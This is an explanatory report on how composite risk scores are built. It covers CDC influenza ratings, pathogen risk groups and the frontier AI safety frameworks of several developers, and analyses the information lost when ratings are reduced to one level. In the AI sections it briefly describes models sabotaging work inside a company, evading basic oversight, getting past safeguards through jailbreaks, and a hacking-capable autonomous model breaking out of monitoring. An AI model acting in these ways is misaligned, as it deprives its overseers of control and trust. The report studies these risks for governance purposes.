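Disease severity ranks first by weight in the impact total and ninth in the emergence total, and its weight is about fourteen times as large for impact. A virus can spread very well without making anyone seriously ill. Antiviral drugs also count more toward impact, with about eleven times the weight they have for emergence. Transmission between laboratory animals counts more toward emergence. Raising that score by three points would add 0.58 to the emergence total but only 0.10 to the impact total.

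For the Texas virus, the weights make little difference. Giving all ten elements equal weight would produce 5.84, which is between the two published totals. They matter more for viruses whose scores are less even. CDC's early assessments included an H5N1 virus from Vietnam and a variant H3N2 virus, related to pig flu, from Indiana:

| Virus | Emergence | Impact | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
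| H5N1, Vietnam, 2004 | 5.18 | 6.60 | 5.89 |
| Variant H3N2, Indiana, 2011 | 6.55 | 5.42 | 5.99 |

The Indiana virus spread well between laboratory animals and attached well to human cells, so it was more likely to emerge. The Vietnam virus caused more severe disease and few people had any immunity to it, so its emergence would have done more damage. Averaging the totals makes the two viruses look almost identical. No single set of weights could serve both monitoring and hospital planning, because someone choosing which virus to watch most closely for signs of human spread would pick the Indiana one, while someone planning hospital beds for the worst case would pick the Vietnam one.

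An AI developer that averaged its ratings across domains would have the same difficulty, because a hospital protecting its computer network and an agency worried about engineered viruses would need the domains weighted differently.

The most recent H5N1 scores appear to be those CDC published on May 2, 2025. According to CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments*, a California virus similar to those in dairy cattle scored 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact, and a Washington State virus similar to those in wild birds and poultry scored 5.21 and 6.00. All four scores are slightly lower than those of the Texas virus, but CDC did not treat the difference as meaningful. Experts using the tool also give the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague for each element, and the resulting ranges for these viruses overlapped.

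The scores are reported to more decimal places than the method justifies. For the Texas virus, the experts' average confidence in the data was 2.26 on a scale from 0 to 4. They disagreed noticeably about two elements, transmission in animal models and global distribution, so CDC recalculated the totals using the lowest and highest scores any expert had given for these. The virus stayed in the moderate band, which is good evidence for the band but little evidence for the second decimal place. CDC also warns that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic.

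Neither total measures the danger today. CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) rated the current H5N1 risk as low for the general population and moderate to high for people in contact with potentially infected animals. In May 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health assessed the worldwide risk from a broader family of H5 viruses as low for the public and low to moderate for people with frequent exposure, depending on local conditions and precautions (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026). A newspaper could therefore accurately report the bird flu risk as "low" if it meant the present danger to the public, or "moderate" if it meant the virus's pandemic potential.

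### Why keep risk groups?

Specialists from six government bodies cannot score every microbe that laboratories keep. They would often have little data, and for most microbes the result wouldn't be worth the effort. The Public Health Agency of Canada considers most pathogens to belong clearly in one of the four risk groups. For those, a longer assessment would usually lead to the same basic precautions.

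The law also needs a boundary that people can identify in advance. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act regulates human pathogens in RG2, RG3 and RG4, and the national biosafety standard has no specific requirements for handling RG1 material. A company can therefore check whether the rules apply before it rents a building, and an inspector can enforce them without first having to settle a scientific dispute. If the law required only "appropriate" precautions, both would be unsure what it required.

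Risk groups also give people who aren't microbiologists a shared vocabulary. A firefighter arriving at a burning laboratory can act on "RG4" faster than on a data sheet. The vocabulary is less reliable across borders, as anthrax shows, but within one country everyone can use the same list.

The strongest argument for risk groups is that they help laboratories that have no expert at hand. WHO's case-by-case method was meant to spare poorer laboratories needless expense, but it relies on skilled assessors, whom those laboratories may find hardest to hire. An inexperienced assessor could miss a hazard and choose precautions that are too weak. A default based on the risk group limits how weak the precautions can be, and it can still be flexible, as it is in Canada. There, the group helps to set the minimum containment, a local assessment can add to it, and the agency can publish an exception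 when the minimum is stricter than the work requires.

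## How do AI developers combine biological, cyber, autonomy and AI research hazards?

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a model a single level for all its hazards, using a form of the highest-domain rule, in which the most hazardous domain sets the level. Both have since dropped that level. Anthropic now lists four capability thresholds, and OpenAI rates models separately in three categories. Google has treated its domains separately since its first framework in 2024. In practice, the highest-domain rule still applies to protecting the weights, because a model has only one set of weights and the company has to guard it well enough for the model's most dangerous capability.

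### Anthropic's 2023 rule

The first Responsible Scaling Policy put a model in ASL-3 for either misuse or autonomy, and misuse was itself a group of hazards. Anthropic planned to test for help with biological weapons first, and then for other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and for cyber attack. The rule therefore covered at least three domains. If a domain counts as 1 when the model is over its threshold and 0 when it is not, the level of any model between ASL-2 and ASL-3 was

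ASL = 2 + max(CBRN, cyber, autonomy)

A model over the biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds was rated 3, the same as a model over only one of them. The formula did not include AI research because Anthropic had no threshold for it yet.

The level determined both the containment measures, which protected the model's weights, and the deployment measures, which covered how people used the model. At ASL-3, containment meant security that would probably stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights and would make theft expensive even for a state. The deployment measures were automated misuse detection, time limits for responding to jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and intensive testing by experts who tried to make the model cause harm.

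These measures came as a package, so a model that reached ASL-3 through autonomy alone would have needed all the protections against misuse, even if it could provide no information about weapons. The package was simple to apply, though, and Anthropic backed it with a strong promise to pause training or delay release if a model's level required safeguards that were not yet in place.

### Why the levels moved from models to safeguards

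In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using ASLs for models and gave each capability threshold its own required safeguards. It said it did this to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of to broad categories of model.

The same update removed autonomy from the rule. The old threshold became a "checkpoint", which led to further testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat, and had since concluded that a model with those abilities would not need ASL-3 protection.

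This correction points to a weakness of the highest-domain rule, which only works if the same level means roughly the same danger in every domain. The 2023 policy would have put a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks in ASL-3 even if it was otherwise harmless, and Anthropic later judged that level too high. A threshold that is too low in one domain can raise the whole model's level, even if the developer has set the others well.

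Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. Its reasons were that a model that crossed it could cause advances too fast for the company to evaluate, and might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

Anthropic's next change, in March 2025, was to drop its promise to define each new level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By then it had two thresholds for CBRN weapons, with the new one covering substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. It had also split AI research into two thresholds, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Defining a single ASL-4 for models would have meant deciding which weapons ability belonged with which research ability, although there is no reason to expect a model to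 gain both at the same time. Anthropic promised instead to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

Even a level that describes only safeguards has to suit every domain that relies on it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The standard served both the lower CBRN threshold and the lower AI research threshold, so Anthropic needed a separate argument for each:

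- For weapons, the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to the model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.
- For AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

Both arguments led to the same answer, so one standard could still serve both thresholds. If only one argument had succeeded, Anthropic would have had to keep the protection for both thresholds or split the standard.

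### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has four thresholds, each with its own planned safeguards.

| Threshold | Which models are over it | Anthropic's planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Those that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | ASL-3 protections or stronger |
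| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Those that can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to governments on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Those that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge | Published reports on the models' capabilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them |
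| Automated research and development | Those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or whose work has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Research into much stronger security, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour |

Cyber attack, one of the misuse risks in 2023, has no threshold of its own here, and the policy's changelog does not explain why.

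The threshold for misaligned AI is closest to the old autonomy domain, but a model must meet all of its conditions, whereas meeting any one was enough under the 2023 rule. The model has to be capable of sabotage and in a position to carry it out. The same model could therefore be over the threshold at a company that lets it write and review most of the code, and under it at a company that uses it for proofreading. The threshold reflects how a model is used as well as its hazard, which is presumably why Anthropic calls the column a "capability or usage threshold".

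The threshold for automated research depends on only one domain, but it affects the safeguards for the others. Anthropic recommends that any developer that crosses it make a strong case that it has guarded against misuse by outsiders, misuse by its own employees (including the chief executive) and harm by the model acting alone. This case covers much more than the harm the model's research ability could do directly, because faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other threats too.

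Anthropic's policy still includes a whole-model label, "highly capable", for any model over the threshold for automated research. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report that covers such a model if the public version leaves out important information. It has also promised to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The label depends only on AI research ability, so a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist but was poor at AI research would not qualify, even though it would be near the top of any scale under the highest-domain rule.

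Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, to include an overall assessment as well as an assessment of each threat. The policy has no formula for combining the separate assessments. The overall assessment is a written judgement about the risk that remains after safeguards, which is different from a level of hazard.

Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the protections on its existing models. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", and it now prefers to state what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument. A numbered level with a published list of controls would leave less room for such disagreement.

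### OpenAI's overall score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, was closer to a hazard profile than Anthropic's scale. OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy). It published these ratings as a scorecard and gave the model an overall score equal to the highest of them.

GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and speech, shows how the rule worked. According to its system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024, the ratings were:

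| Category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| CBRN | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low |
| Overall | Medium |

With Low as 1 and Medium as 2, GPT-4o's overall score is max(1, 1, 2, 1) = 2. Averaging would have given 1.25, which rounds to Low. The Medium rating was for persuasion, which also took the higher of two results. GPT-4o's speech was rated Low, and its written text only just reached Medium. The model's overall score therefore depended on one marginal result for written text.

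Using the maximum suited the decisions OpenAI based on the score. The company would release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. The highest rating is within a limit exactly when every rating is, so one number was enough to check all four categories. An average could have met the limit for release even with one category rated Critical, if the other three were rated Low.

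OpenAI rated models both before and after safeguards, so its scores mixed hazard with risk. For the ratings after safeguards, it ran the capability tests again on the protected model, a method it has since called a "flawed approach". A model that refuses to answer a test question may still be able to answer it, and someone with a good jailbreak might get the answer.

### OpenAI's separate ratings since 2025

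OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no overall score. OpenAI lists twelve changes from the earlier version and gives reasons for several, but the list doesn't include the removal of the overall score. OpenAI did explain that it removed the Low and Medium ratings because they had played no part in how it operated the framework. It may have dropped the overall score for a similar reason, because once only High and Critical were left, each with its own safeguards in each category, few decisions would have depended on an overall score.

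A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention |
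| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of relevant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant | Does AI research better than human scientists, or brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

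Most of these definitions contain an "or", so their ratings already combine several abilities. In the biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritises biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results as the indicator for the whole category. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore get a rating that understated its chemical hazard. Separate domains reduce this problem, but each domain still needs its own rule for combining abilities.

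OpenAI combines the requirements from each category instead of giving a model one overall score. A High rating in any category requires the same security standard for the model's weights. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and only a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour. A model rated High in biology and AI self-improvement would therefore need the security standard and the misuse safeguards. If it were also rated High in cybersecurity, it would need the safeguards against misaligned behaviour too, although its highest rating would still be High.

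If a model is rated Critical, the highest level, in any of the three categories, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The old rule, which set a model's overall score equal to its highest category rating, would lead to the same decision.

OpenAI also has rules that join two domains. It gives no High or Critical rating for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction. But if an autonomous model is High or Critical in any of the three main categories, OpenAI's listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. This is a joint threshold:

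report required if long-range autonomy is present and max(biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement) ≥ High

The reasoning is clearest for cybersecurity. A model that is skilled at hacking and can carry out a long plan might break out of the systems OpenAI uses to confine and monitor it, and the company could then lose track of every other risk.

Low autonomy can also reduce what a cyber rating requires. OpenAI can show that it has dealt with misalignment by showing that the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own. Autonomy then works like pathogenicity in Canada's decision tree, where a low rating makes some of the other factors irrelevant. Low autonomy has a narrower effect, because a model that cannot act alone may still help a human attacker, and OpenAI has separate safeguards for that.

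OpenAI also now has a second list of domains, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under laws such as the EU AI Act and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. The list includes harmful manipulation, according to OpenAI's announcement of the document, although the company had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A model can therefore have two hazard profiles at OpenAI, one for regulators and one for engineers.

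In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so it is unclear whether an overall score will return.

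The rewrite is later than OpenAI had planned. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, but the post still referred readers to the 2025 framework.

### Google's capability levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has used Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) since May 2024. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a domain, then the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google introduced them to catch risks that might appear before a model reaches a CCL, and it applies lighter procedures to them. For example,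 a model at a CCL needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, while a model at a TCL needs only an assessment of that risk.

Google recommends a security level for each CCL, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2+, which Google added, builds on RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Threshold | Description | Recommended security |
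|---|---|---|
| CBRN TCL | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No fixed level |
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
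| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | No fixed level |
| Machine learning research acceleration level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Machine learning research automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

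The numbers in the names of Google's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are not comparable across domains. Every CCL is a "level 1", but Google recommends much stronger security for a model that can automate AI research than for one that can help with cyberattacks. Taking the highest number across domains would give 1 for both models. The recommended security levels share a scale, and each builds on the one below. A model that had reached both the cyber CCL and the research acceleration CCL would need security level 3 to meet both recommendations, so taking the highest security level across domains works in this case.

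Google places three domains at level 2+ for different reasons. It thinks the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be capable of sophisticated theft. States might well want to steal a powerful cyber model, but Google argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage. For manipulation, it points out that the harm would develop more slowly and that society has some defences. In the cyber and manipulation cases, it also considers the harm that tighter security would do to innovation. A change in any one of these arguments could move one domain to another level without moving the other two. The levels are only recommendations, and Google may accept weaker security if, for instance, similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

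Google applies each domain's conditions separately when it decides how people may use a model. For CBRN, cyber and manipulation, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, because a model could do serious damage inside the company. A model that has reached no threshold may be developed further and released, and one that has reached several must meet the conditions for each.

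Version 3.1 also merged misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, with machine learning research. Google gives no reason for this change in its version history. The merged domain has three thresholds in two groups, since a model can become good at evading oversight well before it can automate research. Someone told only that a model has "reached a threshold" in this domain would not know whether Google is worried about deception or the speed of AI progress.

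### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that developers should not tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

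Unlike Google's numbers, the colours are meant to have the same practical meaning in every domain, so anyone could apply the highest-domain rule by taking the worst colour. In its first evaluation report, the laboratory assigned zones to models one risk area at a time, without applying this rule.

### The frameworks side by side

The table gives each framework's rule for combining the domains into an overall level for the model. Where a framework has no overall level, the table shows how the developer combines the domains when choosing safeguards.

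| Framework | Domains | Levels per domain | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Misuse (including CBRN and cyber); autonomy | One defined threshold, for ASL-3 | Highest-domain rule: either domain makes the model ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | CBRN; AI research; autonomy as a checkpoint only | Two thresholds each for CBRN and AI research | No level for the model; each threshold has required safeguards, and some share a standard |
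| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Two, one and one | No level for the model; separate safeguards and a written overall risk assessment |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Four: Low, Medium, High, Critical | Highest-domain rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two: High, Critical | No overall score; requirements add up, with a joint rule for long-range autonomy |
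| Google, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | Two, one, one and three | No overall level; the model must meet the conditions for every threshold it has reached |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Seven areas, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, AI research and self-replication | Two lines, making three zones | No overall zone |

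## What information is lost when a profile is reduced to one level?

Of the frameworks in the table above, only the 2023 ones from Anthropic and OpenAI reduced a model's ratings to one level. Both used the highest-domain rule, which discards most of the profile. The discarded detail would have changed what a developer did about the model in some cases but not in others.

### Counting the loss

If we number the scale used earlier for Alder and Birch from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, Alder's profile becomes (2, 0, 1, 0), in the order biological and chemical, cyber, autonomy, AI research. Four ratings with four possible values each make 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible profiles.

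Under the highest-domain rule, a model stays below level 3 only if none of its ratings is a 3. That leaves three possible values per domain, or 3⁴ = 81 profiles. The other 175, which are 68% of the total, all land in the top level. The same reasoning gives the size of the other levels:

| Level | Number of profiles | Share of all profiles | Bits still needed to identify the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
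| 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 5.9% | 3.91 |
| 2 | 65 | 25.4% | 6.02 |
| 3 | 175 | 68.4% | 7.45 |

The last column uses the standard unit of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 256 profiles are equally likely, finding the right one takes eight such questions, because each answer halves the number of candidates and 2⁸ = 256. Someone who learns that a model is at level 3 still has 175 candidates left, so they are missing log₂ 175 = 7.45 bits. Averaged over all the profiles, the missing information is

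(1 × 0 + 15 × 3.91 + 65 × 6.02 + 175 × 7.45) / 256 = 6.85 bits

The level therefore keeps only 8 − 6.85 = 1.15 bits of the original eight.

Most of this loss comes from having only four levels, since a four-level scale can keep at most 2 bits. The rest comes from profiles crowding at the top level, which gets worse as domains are added. With seven domains on the same scale, 87% of profiles would be at level 3.

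Real profiles are not all equally likely, though. Some skills, such as programming, probably raise several ratings at once, and less information is lost when ratings rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where a model's four ratings are always equal, only four profiles can occur and the level identifies each of them. For an intermediate case, suppose half of all models have four equal ratings and the other half are drawn at random from the 256 profiles. The full profile then carries 5.94 bits and the level keeps 1.81 of them, so the loss is 4.13 bits instead of 6.85. Measurement is needed to find where real models fall between these extremes.

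### Pairs that the ratings do not rank

One model dominates another if it is at least as hazardous in every domain. A model at (2, 1, 1, 0) dominates one at (1, 1, 0, 0), so it is worse regardless of how biology is weighed against hacking. Neither Alder nor Birch dominates the other.

In most pairs of distinct profiles, as with Alder and Birch, neither model dominates the other. In a single domain, there are 16 ways to pair one model's rating with another's, and in 10 of them the first model's rating is at least as high as the second's. Over four domains, this gives 10⁴ = 10,000 ordered pairs in which the first profile is at least as high throughout. The two profiles are identical in 256 of these, so the first model dominates in the other 9,744. There are 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs of distinct profiles, so neither model dominates in 22,896 of them, or 70%.

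A single level cannot leave a pair of models undecided, because it puts every model above, below or equal to every other. The extra ordering comes from the combination rule, not the ratings. The highest-domain rule ranks 9,406 of the 22,896 undecided pairs and treats the rest as equal. For example, it puts (3, 0, 0, 0) above (2, 2, 2, 2), although the second model is more hazardous in three of the four domains. There may be good reasons for that order, such as a belief that one grave danger is worse than four moderate ones, but they are judgements about harm that the assessor has added to the ratings.

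The rule also loses some of the ordering in the ratings. It gives the same level to both models in 3,920 of the 9,744 pairs in which one model dominates the other, such as (3, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3). It never gives the dominating model a lower level, because raising a rating cannot lower the maximum.

Could the domains settle the matter by a vote? The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the organisation wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers this for indices that rank countries. Each statistic acts as a voter who ranks the countries, and each domain could rank models in the same way. Here are three invented models with equal ratings in AI research:

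| Model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Elm | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fir | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Cedar is more hazardous than Fir in two of these three domains, Fir is more hazardous than Elm in two, and Elm is more hazardous than Cedar in two, so a majority vote across domains ranks the models in a circle. Awarding points for each place in each ranking avoids the circle, but the three models tie, and with this method removing one option can change the order of the others. In an example that the OECD takes from the voting theorist Peter Fishburn, four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6 points, and removing the last country reverses the order of the other three. A developer using this method could make one model look more hazardous than another by retiring a third.

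Arrow's impossibility theorem underlies both examples. It shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. The handbook recommends checking which conditions a method breaks and whether they matter for the problem.

### Averages and weights

The average of (3, 0, 0, 0) is 0.75, and the average of (1, 1, 1, 1) is 1. By this measure, a model that could make the most serious contribution to a biological attack is less hazardous than one that is slightly dangerous in every domain, because its low ratings compensate for the high one. The handbook gives a similar example: a country scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as a country scoring 6 on everything.

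For country indices, the handbook suggests a geometric mean as a partial solution. This is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, which is 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. It suits an index in which high scores are good and the designers want to discourage neglect of any one area. It would be a mistake for hazard ratings, where high scores are bad. An uneven model would look even safer than it does under the plain average, and a single 0 would make the whole result 0.

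An assessor who wants high ratings to count for more can raise each one to some power p, average the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. The model at (3, 0, 0, 0) scores higher than the one at (1, 1, 1, 1) when 3ᵖ is greater than 4, or when p is above about 1.26. Choosing 1.3 instead of 1.2 therefore reverses the order of the two models, and the assessor cannot determine from the ratings which value to use.

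Adding the ratings at all is a more basic problem, because the numbers from 0 to 3 only put the levels of danger in order, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 0 to 1. The handbook explains that any relabelling of an ordinal scale is equally valid if it keeps the order. If the assessor calls the top rating 10 instead of 3, the two averages become 2.5 and 1, and the ranking reverses although neither model has changed. The highest-domain rule still gives the same ranking, provided that the assessor relabels every domain in the same way.

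Weights let an assessor count some domains more than others. In a weighted average they also set exchange rates between domains, and justifying those rates requires a common measure of harm. If biology has a weight of 0.4 and the other three domains have 0.2 each, a fall of one step in biology cancels a rise of two steps in cybersecurity, wherever on the scale those steps are. To defend that rate, the assessor would have to estimate the harm at each step in one unit, such as expected deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has one figure for deaths and injuries and another for economic losses, which implies a very rough exchange rate, but a High rating in cybersecurity is not an estimate in either unit.

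Equal weighting is also a choice, because the result depends on how the assessor divides the domains. If an assessor with four domains splits the biological and chemical one in two and still takes the plain average, the combined weight of weapons biology and chemistry rises from a quarter to two fifths. If two domains mostly measure the same skill, the average counts that skill twice.

Different weights can change the results a great deal. The OECD handbook recalculated a United Nations index of technological achievement for 23 countries, using the same eight statistics but five ways of setting the weights. Finland was always first or joint first, but South Korea ranged from second to sixth and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh. The handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. It recommends that designers of composite indices state their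 aims, test other weights and let readers see the separate statistics, but it doesn't conclude that such indices are worthless.

Any weighted sum also assumes that a hazard in one domain does not increase the hazard in another, which is doubtful for a model that can both hack and act autonomously.

### What the highest-domain rule hides

The highest-domain rule avoids compensation between domains, because a model rated 3 in biology is level 3 even if it is harmless elsewhere. The rule doesn't need a common unit of harm, only some assurance that a 3 means roughly the same danger in every domain. Counting one skill under two domains doesn't change the overall level, since the maximum of two equal ratings is that same rating.

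The main weakness of using the maximum is that once one domain reaches the top level, increases in the others no longer change the result. Suppose a developer has a model at (3, 1, 1, 1) and protects it with filters against questions about weapons biology. The developer then trains a better version that can run whole cyberattacks against well-defended targets, which moves the profile to (3, 3, 1, 1). The maximum is still 3. If the developer's policy calls for new safeguards only when the level rises, nobody builds a filter for cyberattacks, and a hospital that follows the published level has no reason to check its network. An unrounded average would have risen from 1.5 to 2.0, showing that the profile had changed but not in which domain.

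Counting every starting profile, there are 768 ways for a model to rise by one step in one domain. Under the rule, 624 of them (81%) leave the level unchanged. Once biology is at 3, the other three ratings can take any of their 64 combinations without affecting the level.

How much the lost information matters depends on which safeguards the level had already triggered. Anthropic's 2023 safeguards for ASL-3 covered misuse in general, so in principle a model that reached that level because of its biology capabilities would already have had some defence against misuse when its hacking improved.

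### What Cox found about risk matrices

Much of the research on coarse ratings is about risk matrices, which are grids that combine a harm's likelihood and severity ratings into a single level, usually a colour. Governments and companies use them for problems ranging from road building to terrorism. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (perhaps less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Hazards of very different sizes can get the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

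The simplest example of such a reversal needs only a two-by-two grid. Hazards with low frequency and low severity are rated low risk, those with high frequency and high severity are rated high, and the mixed ones are rated medium. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and risk is frequency times severity. Suppose also that frequency and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium because its frequency is high, but its risk is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both is rated low, yet its risk is 0.14, more than twice as much. The grid ranks every medium hazard here above every low one, although the medium ones never have a risk above 0.125 and the low ones always do. Anyone choosing which to tackle first would do better by tossing a coin, so Cox describes matrices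 as "worse than useless" for hazards like these. Such hazards aren't unusual, since frequent harms are often mild and severe ones are often rare, partly because people have already worked to prevent the worst.

Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains the three conditions:

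- Every hazard in a red cell must have a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- A hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise must not jump from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
- Cells that contain equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends of the scale, since no grid can manage this everywhere.

Under these conditions, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Points of equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards across the grid, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. The curve through the middle of a shared edge would therefore have some green points above it and some red points below it, so those green points would have more risk than those red ones. For a three-colour 3×3 or 4×4 matrix, only one pattern meets all the conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner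 is red (one cell in the 3×3 matrix, four in the 4×4), and everything else is yellow.

This pattern amounts to taking the lower of the two ratings, whereas the highest-domain rule takes the highest. The rules differ because they combine different things. Likelihood and severity multiply, so the risk is small if either is close to zero. Canada's decision tree treats pathogenicity in much the same way. Domains such as biology and cyber do not multiply, because they are separate routes to harm. Cox's colouring rules therefore apply to combining likelihood and severity within one domain, but not to combining domains. Nobody can call a ranking of whole models wrong in the way that Cox calls a matrix wrong, either, because there is no agreed measure of total harm to check it against.

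Range compression applies to both. So does Cox's point that a category is a poor basis for deciding where to spend money on protection, because the decision also depends on what each measure costs and how much risk it would remove.

### The case for coarse scales

Cox's worst case is mathematically possible. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested whether it occurs in real data. They placed twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit in a matrix, using Canadian estimates of how common each one was and their own judgement of its severity. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), which is the kind of relationship that can produce Cox's worst case.

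The matrix showed clear range compression, with calculated risks in the low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But among the twelve infections, none rated low had a higher calculated risk than any rated medium. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was rated medium and had a risk of 90. Vatanpour and colleagues could produce a reversal only by inventing extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. This is a fair defence, although twelve infections are a small sample, and Canada had already reduced the risks that would have filled the upper part of the matrix.

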